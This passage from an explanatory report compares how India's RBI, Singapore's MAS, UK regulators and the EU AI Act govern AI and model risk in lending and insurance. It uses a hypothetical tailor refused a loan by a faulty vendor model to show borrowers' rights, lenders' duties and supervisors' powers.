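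Kakkar and Varma's main criticism was that a model may be clear to a risk committee while the person refused a loan still has no explanation they can understand. They wanted people to know when a model had materially influenced an important decision, to receive the main reasons, to correct wrong data and to contest the outcome before a human. They also wanted the RBI to settle who pays when a model causes harm. According to their article, others who commented on the draft also asked for compensation, clearer liability and a way to contest decisions.

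Under such a rule, the tailor might receive a letter saying that a model had contributed to the refusal, that the main reasons were a lack of previous loans and a low income, and that the NBFC had recorded the income as ₹22,000 a month. If the tailor earned ₹32,000, the mistake would be obvious, and the NBFC could correct it and have an underwriter review the application again. This would cost very little and give the NBFC information about its model that no internal test could provide.

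EconoTimes' account of the final guidance lists effects on consumers as a factor in risk tiers but mentions no right to reasons, correction or compensation. Kakkar and Varma accepted that the guidance might be the wrong place for detailed complaint rules. The RBI's lending Directions would be a better place because they bind lenders.

### The data governance draft and later AI rules

Under the June draft, lenders should apply their data governance processes to the data they use to develop models. The RBI's July 2026 proposal on those processes appears to have still been a draft in early December. It covers new committees and roles, data quality, and sharing data with third parties, according to *RBI's New Data Governance Rules for Banks, NBFCs*.

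Both drafts apply to the April error. The fintech's "income" field might contain the tailor's declared income, while the vendor's contains total bank deposits. Both figures would be accurate, but the model would still be wrong about the tailor. A validator might discover the mismatch months later, whereas a data owner who had to approve a single definition of income could prevent it. Business Today took the July proposal as a sign that poor data management had become a key supervisory concern for the RBI.

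The RBI has also left open the possibility of more rules specifically on AI. In the June draft, it linked this possibility to Utkarsh 2029, its medium-term strategy, but as of December it had still not set a timetable.

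## Supervisory guidance in Singapore and the United Kingdom

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines on AI two months before the RBI issued its model risk guidance. MAS is Singapore's central bank and supervises its banks, insurers and securities firms. The United Kingdom's regulators apply general rules to AI in finance, including one that makes named managers personally accountable, and have written no separate AI rules for the sector.

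### Singapore's path to its guidelines

In November 2018 MAS published fourteen principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT) for firms that use AI or data analytics to make decisions. The principles are voluntary and mostly general, but a few are specific about customers. Customers should be able to ask what data a firm used and how the data affected the decision. They should also be able to ask for a review and supply more information, which the firm takes into account after verifying it.

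In 2024 MAS reviewed how selected banks managed the risks of their AI models, and that December it published the practices it thought other firms could learn from. Fintech News Singapore's *MAS AI risk management guidelines* reports that MAS based its later draft guidelines on this review. The draft therefore started from practices that large banks already used, although MAS meant it for every financial firm.

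MAS consulted on the draft guidelines from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026. It issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026, and they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, as Tan reported in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026). According to MAS, respondents expressed "strong support" for a principles-based approach proportionate to risk.

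The law firm Linklaters, in *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*, called Singapore's draft guidelines less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act but expected them to require "major compliance uplift exercises". Verdantix's *Singapore Authorities Consider Stepping Up AI Risk Oversight In The Financial Industry* also warned that some firms might find compliance difficult and expensive.

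In March 2026, MAS published an AI risk management toolkit it had developed with 24 banks, insurers and other firms, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026). The toolkit includes a handbook and case studies, and covers AI agents as well as older kinds of AI. A small firm can use the handbook's methods instead of paying a consultant to develop new ones, though the methods come from what MAS called "leading" firms.

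The MAS guidelines have about the same legal force as the RBI's. Breaking one is not an offence, unlike breaking a binding MAS "notice", but MAS considers how well a firm follows the guidelines when it assesses the firm's risk.

### Inventory, materiality and life cycle controls

Firms have one year to prepare for half of the guidelines and two years for the rest, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The draft had proposed one year for all of them.

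| From | What MAS expects |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2027 | Oversight by the board and senior managers; systems for managing AI risk, such as the inventory and materiality assessment |
| 7 October 2028 | Controls across the life cycle of each AI system; enough skilled people and suitable technology |

The order makes sense because a firm has to know what AI it has before it can decide how strictly to control each system. But finding it all can be difficult, because a bank may not know that last month's update added an AI summary button to its document software, or that a branch manager pastes loan files into a public chatbot. An inventory that relies on departments to report their own AI use will miss both, so the bank would do better to check its software contracts and network traffic as well.

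Under the draft, a firm would assess the materiality of each AI use by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. The RBI's June draft used similar factors for AI models. Reliance depends on the lender as well as the model. One lender may refuse everyone who scores below 600, while another gives the score to an underwriter along with the applicant's bank statements. The second lender seems to rely on the model much less. It can check this by counting how often the underwriter disagrees with the model. If the model recommends refusing 1,000 applicants and the underwriter approves only 12 of them, the lender relies on the model almost as much as it would without an underwriter.

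The materiality assessment then determines how strict the life cycle controls should be. In the draft, these controls covered data, fairness, explainability, testing and human oversight before a system went live, and monitoring and change control afterwards. A bank might test a credit model on several groups of borrowers before every update, but only ask staff to report mistakes made by a tool that drafts meeting notes.

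MAS has deferred some questions about AI agents. In July 2026 it began working with the industry on safeguards for them, as Lim reported in *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents* (2026). According to Tan, it plans to ask firms in 2027 what further guidance they need.

### The loan example in Singapore

Suppose the lender in the loan example were a bank in Singapore, and the tailor applied through the same kind of fintech app. MAS would hold the bank accountable for the vendor's model. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that this accountability covers AI that third parties develop, operate or provide. The bank therefore couldn't avoid responsibility by calling the scoring service a software licence.

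How the guidelines would apply to the vendor's faulty April update depends on the year. In April 2027, neither half of the guidelines would apply yet, and the bank would have only the FEAT principles and MAS's general rules on technology and outsourcing. In April 2028, the bank should have the model in its inventory with a high materiality rating, but it would have another six months to put in place the controls that match that rating. April 2029 is the first of these dates when MAS would clearly expect the bank to have tested the update before using it. Two years is a long time to wait when the model already decides who gets a loan, and a careful bank will test updates sooner.

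The FEAT principles would help the tailor more than the guidelines. If the bank had recorded too low an income, the tailor could ask what data it had used, notice the mistake and send proof. This is close to what the lawyers Kakkar and Varma wanted the RBI to give Indian borrowers. But the principles are voluntary, so the tailor could not rely on them to make the bank answer.

However, the lender in the Indian example is an NBFC, and Singapore's closest equivalent for small personal loans is often a licensed moneylender. The Ministry of Law licenses moneylenders, so MAS's guidelines for "all financial institutions" don't cover them. A borrower whom a bank turns down may well go to a moneylender next.

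### The UK's existing rules

The UK has two main financial regulators. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how those firms and tens of thousands of others treat customers. Four sets of their rules matter most for AI.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's (PRA) supervisory statement on model risk, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governing them, developing and using them, validating them independently, and limiting the harm when they perform poorly. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, wrote that the principles were not specific to any technology but "deliberately included factors relevant to the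 use of AI models". In October 2025, the PRA met the chief risk officers of some of the largest firms it regulates to discuss applying the principles to AI, including model tiering, explainability and validation. Breeden said the PRA would build on this work in 2026.

SS1/23 resembles the RBI's guidance in content but covers far fewer firms. It applies to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. Most small banks don't have this permission, and the PRA doesn't regulate non-bank lenders.

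Under the Senior Managers Regime, each firm allocates responsibility for its main activities to named people, whom the regulators must approve. A statement of responsibilities records what each person answers for. If the firm breaks a rule in that person's area, the regulator can take action against the person for failing to take "reasonable steps" to prevent it. Under SS1/23, a bank should also give one of these managers overall responsibility for its model risk framework.

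The best precedent for a bought-in AI model is the failure of an IT system at TSB, a British bank. In 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new platform run by a supplier, and many customers were locked out. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed the supplier properly. A manager who accepts an AI vendor's assurances without checking them could face a similar case.

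Since July 2023 the FCA's Consumer Duty has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The Duty covers product design, price and value, customer understanding, and customer support. Firms must monitor the outcomes, including for different groups of customers. This monitoring requirement covers the effects of an AI model even if nobody at the firm can explain how the model works.

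The UK Treasury can designate a technology supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The regulators can then set rules for the services the supplier provides to financial firms, demand information from it and take action against it directly. The firms remain responsible for managing the risk. The regulators published the detailed rules in November 2024, but Breeden wrote on 1 April 2026 that the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers. Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud were among the expected candidates, according to *Regulators and govt are ‘not doing enough’ to manage AI risks* (Sagar, 2026).

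### Live testing with the FCA

The FCA also helps firms test AI. Firms with a system almost ready for customers can try it in real conditions through AI Live Testing. FCA staff and technical specialists discuss with each firm what it should measure and which risks it has missed. The firm must still follow every rule, and taking part does not mean the FCA has approved the system. For firms at an earlier stage, the FCA offers a "Supercharged Sandbox" with support from the chip company NVIDIA.

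Live testing suits credit models because a lender can't learn everything about them from old data. A lender might use a new model for three months on 500 applicants who earn in cash, have underwriters check every refusal, and compare missed first payments with those under the old model. The FCA would see the results as they came in and could warn other lenders about a common mistake. Three months is too short to measure defaults on a one-year loan, so a good result would still be provisional.

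The main weakness of the FCA's live testing scheme is that it is voluntary. A lender that has neglected its model is unlikely to invite the FCA to look at it, so the FCA can learn much more about good practice than about the worst. Live testing also takes specialist time for each firm, so it could not replace ordinary supervision of thousands of lenders.

### The argument over "wait and see"

On 20 January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised this approach in its report *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026). The committee had received 84 written submissions, as well as letters from six large AI and cloud providers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). It had heard that more than 75% of UK financial firms were using AI. It concluded that the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury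 had adopted a "wait-and-see approach" and were exposing the public to potentially serious harm, as Jones reported in *Financial services exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks* (2026).

The committee made three main demands, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026). It wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests of how firms would cope with a market shock set off by automated systems. It wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026, and the FCA to publish guidance by the same date on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how well senior managers have to understand it.

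It is unclear how much the last demand requires. The manager responsible for lending at a small firm can't be expected to follow the mathematics of a vendor's model, but could reasonably be expected to know that the vendor can update it without notice, that its training data included no borrowers like the tailor, and who would notice if refusals jumped. Without guidance, managers might reject a useful model out of caution, or carelessly assume that a signed contract counts as a reasonable step.

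On 16 April 2026, Parliament published the replies to the Treasury Committee's report on AI in financial services. The Treasury agreed that safe adoption of AI offered significant opportunities, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). In the Bank's letter, Breeden rejected the phrase "wait and see" and pointed to the model risk principles, a regular survey of firms' use of AI, a consortium with the industry and the PRA's decision to make AI a supervisory priority for 2026.

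Breeden accepted that stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable but did not promise a separate AI stress test. The Bank was instead adding AI scenarios to its broader exercises and its cyber tests. It was also developing simulations with foreign counterparts to find out when AI trading agents might herd. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had found that firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the financial system, but it expected the risk to grow, "potentially rapidly".

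The committee's phrase was somewhat unfair to the Bank, which had written model risk principles with AI in mind three years earlier. But much of Breeden's letter describes surveys, roundtables and working groups, which help the Bank understand AI without changing what banks have to do. The criticism is strongest on critical third parties. The law and detailed rules were already in place, but seventeen months after the regulators published the rules, the Treasury was still gathering evidence for its first designation.

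### The outcome of the Mills Review

The FCA began its own review in January 2026, led by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) drew on 140 written submissions and reported on 6 July. Its main conclusion was that the UK's regulatory framework is sound and needs to be adapted rather than replaced. No firm asked to change the basic accountability of senior managers, but firms wanted to know how to comply as they automated more of their work.

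Mills described five roles that a person can have alongside AI. An "operator" uses AI as a tool, a "collaborator" works with it, and a "consultant" decides after AI has made a recommendation. An "approver" authorises what AI has prepared, and an "observer" watches while AI acts within set limits. Mills judged that the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty work well for the first three roles, but are harder to apply when the person is an approver and much harder when the person is an observer.

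| Rules | Where Mills found the first serious pressure | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime | Observer | A manager may struggle to show meaningful control |
| Consumer Duty | Observer | Customers may not understand or truly consent to continuous automated decisions |
| Operational resilience | Approver | Many firms may depend on the same model or provider |
| The boundary of regulation | Consultant | General-purpose chatbots may give something like financial advice |

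This scale is useful, but it can make the pressure sound more distant than it is. If a lender's system automatically refuses everyone with a score below 600, the lender's staff are arguably already observers, and lenders have used automatic cut-offs for decades. They have coped partly because old scorecards changed slowly and a manager could read them. Automatic decisions are now harder to oversee when the model both changes often and belongs to somebody else. A lender could make oversight much easier by freezing the model between tests.

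Mills made seven non-binding recommendations to the FCA's board. The most urgent is to review, within three to six months, how people use general-purpose AI tools for money matters and whether regulation should cover those tools. The FCA's survey for the Mills Review found that about 26% of consumers trusted such tools for financial advice, and few knew that they might have no formal route to compensation. SEBI's Regulation 16C leaves the same gap in protection for users in India.

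Mills also recommended that the FCA clarify what counts as reasonable steps, and that it assess AI models itself instead of relying on what firms and vendors report. Mills proposed a plan for incidents that hit many firms at once, and AI tools the FCA could use to look for patterns across firms that no single lender could see, such as delivery riders losing access to credit almost everywhere.

In the FCA's press release, its chair, Ashley Alder, welcomed the report and defended the regulator's reliance on the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime. The FCA also promised a publication on good and poor practice later in 2026, which may meet part of the committee's demand for guidance. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the law firm A&O Shearman expected the two regimes to stay as they are, with some clarification for autonomous AI. So far, the Mills Review has led to a programme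 of work but no new rules.

### The loan example in the UK

In the UK, the tailor's lender would need the FCA's permission, as the NBFC needs the RBI's. The loan would be worth about £500, and a loan that small to a sole trader counts as consumer credit. The fintech would normally need permission too, because introducing borrowers to lenders is a regulated activity called credit broking. In India, by contrast, the fintech needs no licence. The vendor probably wouldn't need permission in the UK if it only supplied a model.

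SS1/23 would not apply, since the lender isn't a bank. UK regulators would not expect it to keep an inventory of models with risk tiers or have each model independently validated. In its guidance, the RBI expects even a small NBFC to do both. The UK lender would have to assess whether the tailor could afford the loan, but it could choose how to check the model.

The Consumer Duty would still give the lender a good reason to check. Suppose it approved 6,400 applicants a month before the vendor's faulty April update, including 800 who earned their living in cash. After the update, it wrongly refuses 400 of those 800. Total approvals fall by about 6%, which a manager might put down to a quiet month, but approvals of cash earners fall by half. A lender that monitored outcomes for different groups, as the Duty expects, would probably notice in May, two months earlier than the analyst in the Indian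 version of the example, who noticed in July.

The lender would also have to put things right for the 800 borrowers it had overcharged. The FCA expects a firm that has caused foreseeable harm to act in good faith to remedy it, with compensation where appropriate. The 1,200 refused applicants would have a weaker claim, because the Duty does not give anyone a right to a loan.

The tailor's best protection would come from UK data protection law, which the FCA doesn't enforce. If a system makes an important decision about a person without meaningful human involvement, the firm has to tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human review it. The tailor could then point out that the income was wrong. An employee who just clicks "confirm" on every refusal would not count as meaningful involvement.

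The lender would have up to eight weeks to reply to a complaint from the tailor, compared with 30 days in India. The tailor could then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which usually lets lenders decide whom to lend to but can examine whether they treated an applicant fairly.

The FCA could also ask who was responsible, which at a small lender would probably be the chief executive. It would have to show that the lender had broken a rule and that the chief executive had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Chief executives would have a strong defence if they had tested each update, tracked refusals for each group and acted within days, but not if they had never asked whether the vendor could change the model.

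### Where they ask more or less than the RBI

| Subject | RBI guidance | Singapore | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | All models | AI only | SS1/23: all models; other rules: whatever the firm does |
| Small firms | Every size of bank and NBFC | Every firm MAS regulates, but not moneylenders | SS1/23 leaves most out; the Consumer Duty and Senior Managers Regime include them |
| Named personal accountability | People named in the lender's own inventory | Separate, non-binding guidelines | Regulators approve senior managers and can fine them |
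| Reasons for a refused borrower | No such right | On request, under voluntary principles | Right to contest a fully automated decision |
| Technology providers | Through the lender's contract | Mainly through the firm | Direct powers over designated providers |
| Start | No date reported | October 2027 and October 2028 | In effect |

The RBI's guidance covers simple tools that MAS's AI guidelines would not, such as the pricing spreadsheet with the wrongly copied formula, although borrowers would lose just as much money as if an AI model had made the same error. But a guideline limited to AI is easier for a small firm to follow, because the firm doesn't have to decide which of its spreadsheets are covered.

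The RBI's approach also requires more of small lenders than SS1/23 does. The PRA's approach spares small banks the cost of validating every model, but it does not cover large non-bank lenders. A lender with two million borrowers and no bank licence can make more damaging mistakes than a bank with 20,000 borrowers. The RBI's approach covers both, at a higher cost to small co-operative banks.

The UK requires more personal accountability than India does. Under the RBI's June draft, a lender names each model's owner and validator in its inventory, but the RBI does not approve these people for the role, and the draft attaches no personal penalty to it. The RBI can remove directors of banks and NBFCs in serious cases, but that is too drastic a response to an untested model update. Singapore falls between the two. Since 2021, MAS has expected firms to identify the senior managers responsible for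 their core functions, but under guidelines rather than a law like the UK's.

Personal liability gives a named manager a reason to ask awkward questions before a launch, which a fine on the lender may not do, since its shareholders pay it. Mills thought this could restrain firms that would otherwise treat penalties as a cost of growth. But it also gives managers a reason to keep an old model, because they might be fined for using a new one but will never be fined for refusing the tailor a loan. At a small NBFC the change might make little difference, since everyone already knows that the managing director is responsible. It would matter more at a large bank, where the technology, credit and risk departments can each assume that another has checked the model.

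The UK has the strongest powers over technology providers, but they apply only to providers the Treasury has designated. The RBI depends on lenders' contracts to reach a vendor, whereas UK regulators can reach a designated provider without one. That would help greatly with a large cloud company, which could easily refuse the terms a small lender asks for.

It would not cover the vendor in the loan example, because the vendor's failure would not threaten the stability of the financial system. If forty lenders used its model and each approved 6,000 loans a month of ₹60,000 each, the model would affect 240,000 borrowers a month, but the loans would total ₹1,440 crore (₹14.4 billion), a tiny part of Indian lending. Mills saw this limit in the UK regime and recommended that the FCA consider asking the government for powers that go beyond systemic risk. For a vendor of this size, the forty lenders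 could probably arrange a joint audit, which the RBI's outsourcing rules already allow, sooner than the government could pass a new law.

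## The EU's AI Act and financial firms

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, entered into force in August 2024. It classes the scoring of individual borrowers as high-risk and puts duties backed by fines on both the firms that build scoring models and the lenders that use them. Most of these duties will not apply until December 2027. Until then, a borrower's most useful rights come from EU data protection law and two court rulings on credit scores.

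### Why credit scoring is high-risk and fraud detection is not

The Act classifies AI by what people use it for. A Council of the EU document lists four classes: unacceptable risk, high risk, transparency risk, and minimal or no risk. The Act bans practices in the first class, such as certain kinds of social scoring. A bank's chatbot normally falls in the transparency class, so customers have to know they are dealing with software. A program that sorts office email falls in the last class and carries hardly any duties.

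Under the RBI's guidance, each lender sets its own risk tiers, whereas the EU's legislators listed the high-risk uses in Annex III to the Act. One entry covers AI "intended to be used to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons", as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) quotes it. Another covers AI that assesses risk and sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. A lender can't put its credit model in a lower tier to save money, although it can try to argue that the model doesn't evaluate creditworthiness.

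The reasons are in recital 58 of the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. According to the recital, a credit score can affect whether someone gets housing, electricity or a phone contract, and a scoring model may repeat old patterns of discrimination. For insurance, it also mentions financial exclusion. Motor insurance is not on the list, so an AI system that charges a nurse more for driving home at 2 a.m. would not count as high-risk.

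The credit entry excludes AI that detects financial fraud, probably because banks have legal duties to look for fraud and because a detailed explanation of how a fraud model works would help fraudsters. But a false alarm can harm an honest customer more than being wrongly refused a small loan.

On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. According to the law firm William Fry, the draft classifies a whole system as high-risk if any of its functions is high-risk. A product that both spots forged payslips and scores applicants would therefore be high-risk despite the fraud exemption.

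The Act also has exceptions for minor tasks. The European Commission gives the example of software that only organises information from job applicants' CVs. Software that copies an income figure from a bank statement into a form would probably qualify too. A system that profiles people never qualifies, as the law firm Cuatrecasas points out, and credit scoring almost always involves profiling. The Commission's guidelines will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The final version is due by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company.

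### What the vendor and the lender have to do

Under the Act, the firm that develops a system and puts it on the market is the "provider", and the firm that uses it is the "deployer". In the loan example, the vendor is the provider and the lender is the deployer. A bank that builds its own credit model is both.

| Duty for a high-risk system | Who has it | Can a bank use existing financial rules? |
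|---|---|---|
| Manage risks throughout the system's life | Provider | Yes, it can combine this with its existing risk procedures |
| Use relevant, representative data and check it for bias | Provider; deployer for data it controls | No special provision |
| Write technical documentation and keep it for ten years | Provider | It can keep this with its other regulatory records |
| Log events automatically and keep the logs for at least six months | Provider builds the logging; both keep the logs they control | It can keep these with its other regulatory records |
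| Run a quality management system | Provider | Mostly, through its internal governance rules |
| Make human oversight possible, and assign competent people to it | Provider designs it; deployer staffs it | No special provision |
| Monitor the system in use | Deployer, with follow-up by the provider | Yes for the deployer, through its internal governance rules |
| Register the system in an EU database | Provider | No |
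| Assess the effect on people's fundamental rights | Deployer | It can reuse parts of its data protection assessment |
| Tell people about the AI and explain decisions | Deployer | No special provision |

Firms that use AI to score borrowers or price life and health insurance must assess its effects on fundamental rights, which most private firms don't have to do. Before first using a model, a lender would describe how it will use the scores, who could be harmed, who will oversee the system and how people can complain. It would then send the results to the authority that enforces the Act. A sensible assessment would include people who earn in cash among those who could be harmed.

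The Act requires the vendor to give the lender instructions that cover the model's accuracy, its known limits and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. An Indian NBFC has to negotiate with its vendor to get this information.

The Act lets providers of credit models assess their own compliance. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can require assessment by an outside body. The RBI's guidance is stricter on this point because it calls for independent validation.

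The Act applies to providers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based (amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). A vendor in Bengaluru that sells scores to a lender in Lisbon will therefore have to comply.

### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July. The legislators explained that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the Act.

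| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most bans on unacceptable practices; the duty to improve staff's understanding of AI, which the Omnibus has since softened |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other provisions, including the disclosure of chatbots |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for uses in Annex III, including credit scoring and life and health insurance pricing |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

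Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the delay but still had to comply with chatbot disclosure rules from August 2026. National authorities gained their enforcement powers on the same day, although Data Protection Report (2026) notes that a country can start enforcing only once it has set up its authorities.

The start date for the right to an explanation is less clear. The Omnibus did not delay the chapter that contains it, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so a borrower who relied on it today would probably fail.

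Systems already in use get a further exemption. If a vendor puts a scoring system on the market before 2 December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules apply to it only after its design changes significantly. A vendor that sells its system to one lender in November 2027 could keep selling the same version to others in 2029. This gives vendors a reason to leave old models unchanged, even if they have drifted. The Omnibus does not specify whether retraining a model on new loans counts as a change in its design.

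### Who supervises banks under the Act

The national authority that supervises a bank normally also enforces the Act for AI the bank uses in its financial services, though a country may choose another authority. The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, does not enforce the Act. The Commission's AI Office has exclusive power over some systems built on general-purpose models, but the Omnibus excludes systems provided by financial institutions from that power. The vendor in the loan example is not a financial institution, so it would probably answer to a different national authority from the lender.

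The *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 13 March 2026* (2026) welcomed the AI Act provisions that let banks meet some duties through financial rules, because they avoid double reporting. It also warned of conflicting supervision. The Act does not treat the models banks use to calculate their capital as high-risk, but banking law requires those models to play an essential part in approving loans, so they are closely tied to the credit scoring models that the Act does cover.

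A banking supervisor might notice that a bank has made few loans to cash earners and tell it to assume that more of them will default. The authority enforcing the AI Act might tell the same bank to stop marking cash earners down without evidence. Both instructions are reasonable, but the bank would struggle to follow both. The ECB asked for a clear legal power to share information with the other authorities, but the Omnibus does not contain one. The ECB conceded that sharing information would not fully remove the conflict.

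The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates national banking supervisors, was more relaxed. It compared the Act with EU laws on bank capital, consumer credit, mortgages and payments, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA factsheet on implications of EU AI Act for banking and payments sector* (2025). Regulation Tomorrow reported that the EBA found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines, but planned to promote a common supervisory approach in 2026 and 2027. The EBA and the ECB can both be right, since supervisors who examine a model at different times may want different things from it even when the laws they apply don't conflict.

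Supervisors will have plenty to examine, since 92% of EU banks deploy AI, according to the EBA's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025). Linklaters reports that the ECB found few banks had adapted their data management to AI, though banks had begun to list their systems and assess their own compliance.

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) issued an opinion in August 2025 on insurers' use of AI that the Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. The opinion explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to such AI and adds no new duties. Its guidance on fairness, data, record-keeping, explainability, human oversight and security applies in proportion to the risk.

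EIOPA's opinion would probably cover the model that flagged the Lucknow shopkeeper's dengue claim, because it screens claims for fraud and doesn't price insurance. A supervisor could then ask the insurer how staff check flagged claims, but the shopkeeper could not enforce the opinion. IRDAI could issue something similar without a new law, since most of the opinion's principles have counterparts in IRDAI's general rules.

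### The court rulings on credit scores

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person. Credit bureaus long argued that they only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court of Justice addressed this argument in a December 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a large German credit bureau.

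A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative score from SCHUFA, a credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and to delete data she said was wrong. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept each factor's weight secret. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR permits such decisions only in limited cases, for example with explicit consent, and normally with safeguards such as human review.

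The Court was concerned that borrowers would lose protection if only the lender counted as making a decision. The lender would have to explain a score it did not understand, while the bureau that understood it would have no duty to the borrower. The tailor in Nagpur faces this gap when the NBFC's complaints officer can see only the score of 580.

The second case, in February 2025, concerned what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she was entitled to know, in understandable terms, how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach the result. Sending her a complex formula would not be enough, but it might be acceptable to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

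Dun & Bradstreet also relied on trade secrecy. The Court ruled that a firm making this claim must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the firm's interest against the customer's. A vendor can still protect its source code under this ruling, but it can't use trade secrecy to refuse all explanation.

The rulings don't specify how much a lender must rely on a score to count as drawing strongly on it. A lender that refuses everyone below 600 clearly does, but one whose underwriters read the whole file and overrule the score in a third of cases probably doesn't.

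### The loan example in the EU

Suppose the tailor applies for a €600 loan in an EU country in April 2028. The vendor first sold its scoring system that January, so the Act applies in full. The lender has recorded the tailor's monthly income as €1,100 when it is €1,600. The tailor's score is 580, and the lender refuses the loan.

Under the Act, the lender has to tell the tailor that it uses a high-risk AI system for such decisions. If the tailor asks, the lender also has to explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling makes the answer more useful. For example, the lender or vendor might write that a recorded income of €1,500 instead of €1,100 would have raised the score to 600. The tailor would see the mistake and could ask for a correction and a human review.

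The Act's wording covers the tailor because it refers to natural persons, whatever they want the money for. EU consumer credit law separately gives consumers a right to human review of an automated credit assessment, but someone borrowing to buy a sewing machine for a business does not count as a consumer.

The vendor's faulty update, which misjudges people who earn in cash, arrives the same April. If the update is a substantial modification, the vendor has to assess the system's compliance again before releasing it. Even if the vendor called the update routine retraining and skipped this step, it would still have to monitor the system's performance. Once it had reason to think the system broke the Act's requirements, it would have to correct the system and inform the lenders, so all forty would hear about an error that one of them had found. In India, whether the other lenders hear about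 the error depends on each NBFC's contract.

The lender could also test whether the update hurts an ethnic or religious minority. The Omnibus allows providers and deployers to use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias if other data would not be enough. They must protect the data, delete it afterwards and not share it with other parties. The lender therefore couldn't send data on its borrowers' ethnicity to the vendor and would have to compare the groups itself. Indian lenders have no comparable guidance on testing for bias by caste or religion.

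The maximum fine for breaching most high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, it is whichever is lower. A vendor with a turnover of €5 million could pay at most €150,000, while a large bank using the same model could pay €15 million or more. The Act does not list the rights assessment or the explanation to borrowers among the duties that carry this fine, so national law sets the penalties for those.

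These rules do not guarantee compensation for the 1,200 wrongly refused applicants. The AI Act creates no right to it. The GDPR provides one only for damage caused by a breach of the GDPR, and a bad prediction is not always a breach. The applicants would at least know that AI was involved and that they could ask about it.

### What India could gain or lose by following the EU

| Question | EU | India |
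|---|---|---|
| What can a refused borrower demand? | An explanation, and human review of an automated decision | A reply to a complaint, with no required content |
| Who has duties for a bought model? | The vendor and the lender | The lender, which relies on its contract with the vendor |
| Who checks the model? | The vendor itself | A validator independent of the model's developers and users |
| What happens to a firm that falls short? | Fines under the AI Act or the GDPR | Questions from RBI inspectors; a penalty only if it also breaks a binding rule |
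| When does it apply? | GDPR rights now; AI Act duties for credit scoring from December 2027 | Guidance issued in December 2026, with no reported deadline |

India's data protection Act contains no general right to an explanation, and the RBI's June draft let lenders set their own explainability thresholds. An Indian lender could therefore decide that a model is clear enough without the borrower having any say.

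Critics of the EU's approach usually object to its cost. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Jordan Mills, 2026) attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. At ₹105 to the euro, that is about ₹25 lakh to ₹42 lakh, which a small co-operative bank could hardly afford for a model of its own. But if a vendor sells one model to forty lenders, the higher figure comes to about €1,000 per lender.

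The RBI's approach could cost more in total. If forty NBFCs each paid ₹3 lakh to validate the same model instead of sharing a validator, they would spend ₹1.2 crore between them, although each would learn how the model works on its own borrowers.

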